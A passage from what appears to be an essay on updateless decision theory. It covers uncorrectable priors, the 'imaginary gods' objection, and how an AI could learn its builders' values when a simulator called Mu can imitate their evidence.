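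The same post raised the concern that a UDT agent with a broad prior would obey "imaginary Gods". A commenter asked whether UDT was really worse than other theories, since an ordinary Bayesian agent might also believe that a god will reward it after death for not eating apples. That agent would avoid apples all its life, because no observation before death could change its mind. The commenter thought that a reasonable prior should solve the problem for both kinds of agent. A participant in *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky the view that superintelligences built in the real world will very probably avoid priors that evidence cannot correct, and disagrees with it.

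Updating can solve part of the problem, as the coin and the apples show. An agent that updates will stop making sacrifices for universes where the coin landed heads, because it has seen tails. But Mu's simulations, like the god who rewards people after death, are consistent with everything the agent has seen, so under Eventual Learning the AI would still be uncertain about Mu after a million days.

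Wyeth's standard is harder to meet here than in the coin case. The AI's builders, whether humans or mumans, know what they value, and an AI that also knew their values could choose its policy as in the first two rows of the table. But the AI can learn those values only from what its builders say and do, which Mu can imitate. It therefore needs a prior about what such evidence means, and its designers have to supply that prior.
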